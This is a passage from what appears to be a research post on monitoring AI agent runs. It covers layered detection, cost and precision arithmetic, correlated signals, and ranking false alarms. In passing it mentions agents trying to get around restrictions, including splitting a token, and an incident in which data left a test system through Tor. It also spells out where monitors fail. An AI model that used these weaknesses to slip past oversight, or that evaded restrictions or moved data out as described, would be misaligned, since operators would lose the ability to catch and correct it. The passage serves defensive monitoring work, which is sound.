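Reviewing whole runs gives a monitor more evidence for each decision, but this monitor looks for attempts to get around a restriction. A count of tool names over the same run probably would not have distinguished splitting a token from ordinary programming.

### Using a weak signal to choose what to read

An alarm that only selects runs for a better check can be useful even if most of its alerts are false. The statistics in Google's two-layer product are used this way, and Naagarajan and Streif likewise recommend using their detector to rank runs for human review.

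Suppose an operator has a million runs, of which 100 are bad. The operator could use a filter like Naagarajan and Streif's combined detector, with a recall of 63.2% and a false-positive rate of 10%. A language model could then check the content of the flagged runs. Assume this second monitor has a recall of 90% and a false-positive rate of 0.1%.

| Method | Bad runs flagged | Normal runs flagged | Precision |
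|---|---|---|---|
| Filter alone | 63 | 99,990 | 0.06% |
| Content monitor on every run | 90 | 1,000 | 8% |
| Filter, then content monitor | 57 | 100 | 36% |

The filter cuts the number of runs the content monitor has to read from a million to about 100,000. If the monitor read 100,000 runs picked at random, it would catch only 9 bad ones, so the filter helps a lot despite its very low precision.

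With the filter, the operator misses 33 of the 90 bad runs that the content monitor could have caught. At 10 cents per run, the filter saves about $90,000, or roughly $2,700 for each bad run missed. That saving would be worthwhile if the typical bad run wasted an hour of computing time, but not if it leaked a customer database.

The second check must also be better than the first. In Naagarajan and Streif's tests, the language model judge labeled 99% of runs as failures, and its scores ranked runs no better than chance. Success on tau-bench depends on the final state of a database, which the judge had no access to, and a successful run and a failed one could both end with the same polite message.

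OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes a longer sequence for the company's own agents: probes of the model's activations, a model-based reviewer, an investigative agent, an automated investigation and finally a human response. The first layer, which needs little compute, reads the model's internal state rather than measuring a statistic of its tool calls.

Some simple signs are also far more informative than a change in diversity. AISI discovered its incident when its security team noticed data leaving a test system through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. Normal runs presumably had little reason to use Tor, so a single connection was enough to justify an investigation. Staff stopped all the runs within an hour of the alert.

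### When two signals are better than one

The 36% in the table assumes that the filter and the content monitor make independent mistakes. If two signals are independent among both bad runs and normal runs, their likelihood ratios multiply:

odds after both flags = odds before × (r₁ / f₁) × (r₂ / f₂)

The filter's likelihood ratio is 6.3. If a second, independent signal with the same error rates also flags a run, the combined ratio is 40, and the odds that the run is bad rise from 1 in 10,000 to about 1 in 250. Five such signals would all have to flag the same run to bring the odds to even. An operator who required all five would miss 90% of bad runs.

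Multiplying the likelihood ratios can badly overstate the evidence when signals are not independent. As an extreme example, an operator could calculate tool entropy in both bits and nats and treat the results as two signals. They would always agree, so the second would add no information, but multiplying would still raise the likelihood ratio from 6.3 to 40. Entropy and run length are a more realistic pair, since Cho and colleagues found that they are correlated in real agent runs.

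The same problem can undo the benefit of the filter. In the example above, the content monitor would wrongly flag about 1,000 of the million runs. If unusual but harmless work triggers both methods, the filter might select all 1,000. The final list would then contain 57 bad runs and 1,000 normal ones, for a precision of 5%. That is lower than the 8% the content monitor achieves by itself, although the operator would still avoid reading 900,000 runs.

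Naagarajan and Streif's data contain an example of overlap. Among the 144 failed runs in the smaller test set, the activation signal flagged 80 and the text signal flagged 90.

| | Observed | Expected if independent |
|---|---|---|
| Both signals flag the run | 62 | 50 |
| Only one does | 46 | 70 |
| Neither does | 36 | 24 |

The signals tended to catch the same failures. Combining them with the check for tool errors caught 91 failures at the 10% false-positive rate, one more than the text signal alone. The test included only 21 successful runs, too few to show how far the signals' false alarms overlap.

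An operator could also wait for further alarms from the same agent before acting. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* analyses policies based on waiting times, because responding to every signal is expensive and ignoring them all makes the detector useless. Further alarms add less evidence of drift if they share a harmless cause, such as a new tool.

### Sorting the alarms afterwards

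Another approach leaves the detector unchanged and looks for the alarms most likely to be false. Yan, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Positive-Unlabeled Learning for Agent Safety False Alarm Auditing*, tested this on 510 alarms from three safety monitors, in four combinations of monitor and benchmark. Although these monitors judge the content of a run rather than the statistics of its tool calls, 239 of the alarms (47%) were for safe runs, and the share ranged from 39.4% to 57.9% across the four combinations.

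Raising the alarm threshold would not have helped much, because true and false alarms had similar scores. Of the 27 alarms that the monitors rated least risky, 12 were false, compared with about 13 expected in a random sample of 27 alarms.

Yan and colleagues instead trained a model to rank the alarms. For each combination, the training data consisted of 40 runs known to be safe and a set of unlabeled alarms. False alarms are also safe runs, but none of the 40 had set off the monitor. A model that learned only to tell the 40 runs from the alarms would therefore repeat the monitor's mistakes.

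To avoid this, the method shifts the safe examples towards the boundary where the monitor starts to raise alarms. It also reduces the penalty for rating an alarm as safe when the alarm could plausibly be false. Several models trained this way each produce a ranking, and a final model learns the order they broadly agree on.

| Ranking method | False alarms in the top 27 | False alarms in the top 104 |
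|---|---|---|
| The monitors' own scores | 12 | 50 |
| A language model that judges each run again | 18 | 50 |
| Yan and colleagues' method | 22.7 | 65 |

The new method's figures are averages over three training runs. On a larger benchmark with 4,054 alarms, the new method found 94 false alarms in the top 5%, compared with 71 for the best competing method.

The ranking is not accurate enough for an operator to dismiss alarms without reading them. About four of the top 27 alarms were genuine, as were 39 of the top 104. Yan and colleagues therefore keep every alarm active and use the ranking only to decide which ones people should review first.

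True and false alarms were almost equally common in these tests, so finding a false one took some skill. If bad runs are so rare that only one alarm in 1,600 is genuine, 27 alarms picked at random will almost certainly all be false. The operator then needs to find the genuine alarm instead, and a ranking that puts 15% of genuine alarms among the likeliest mistakes could hide it.
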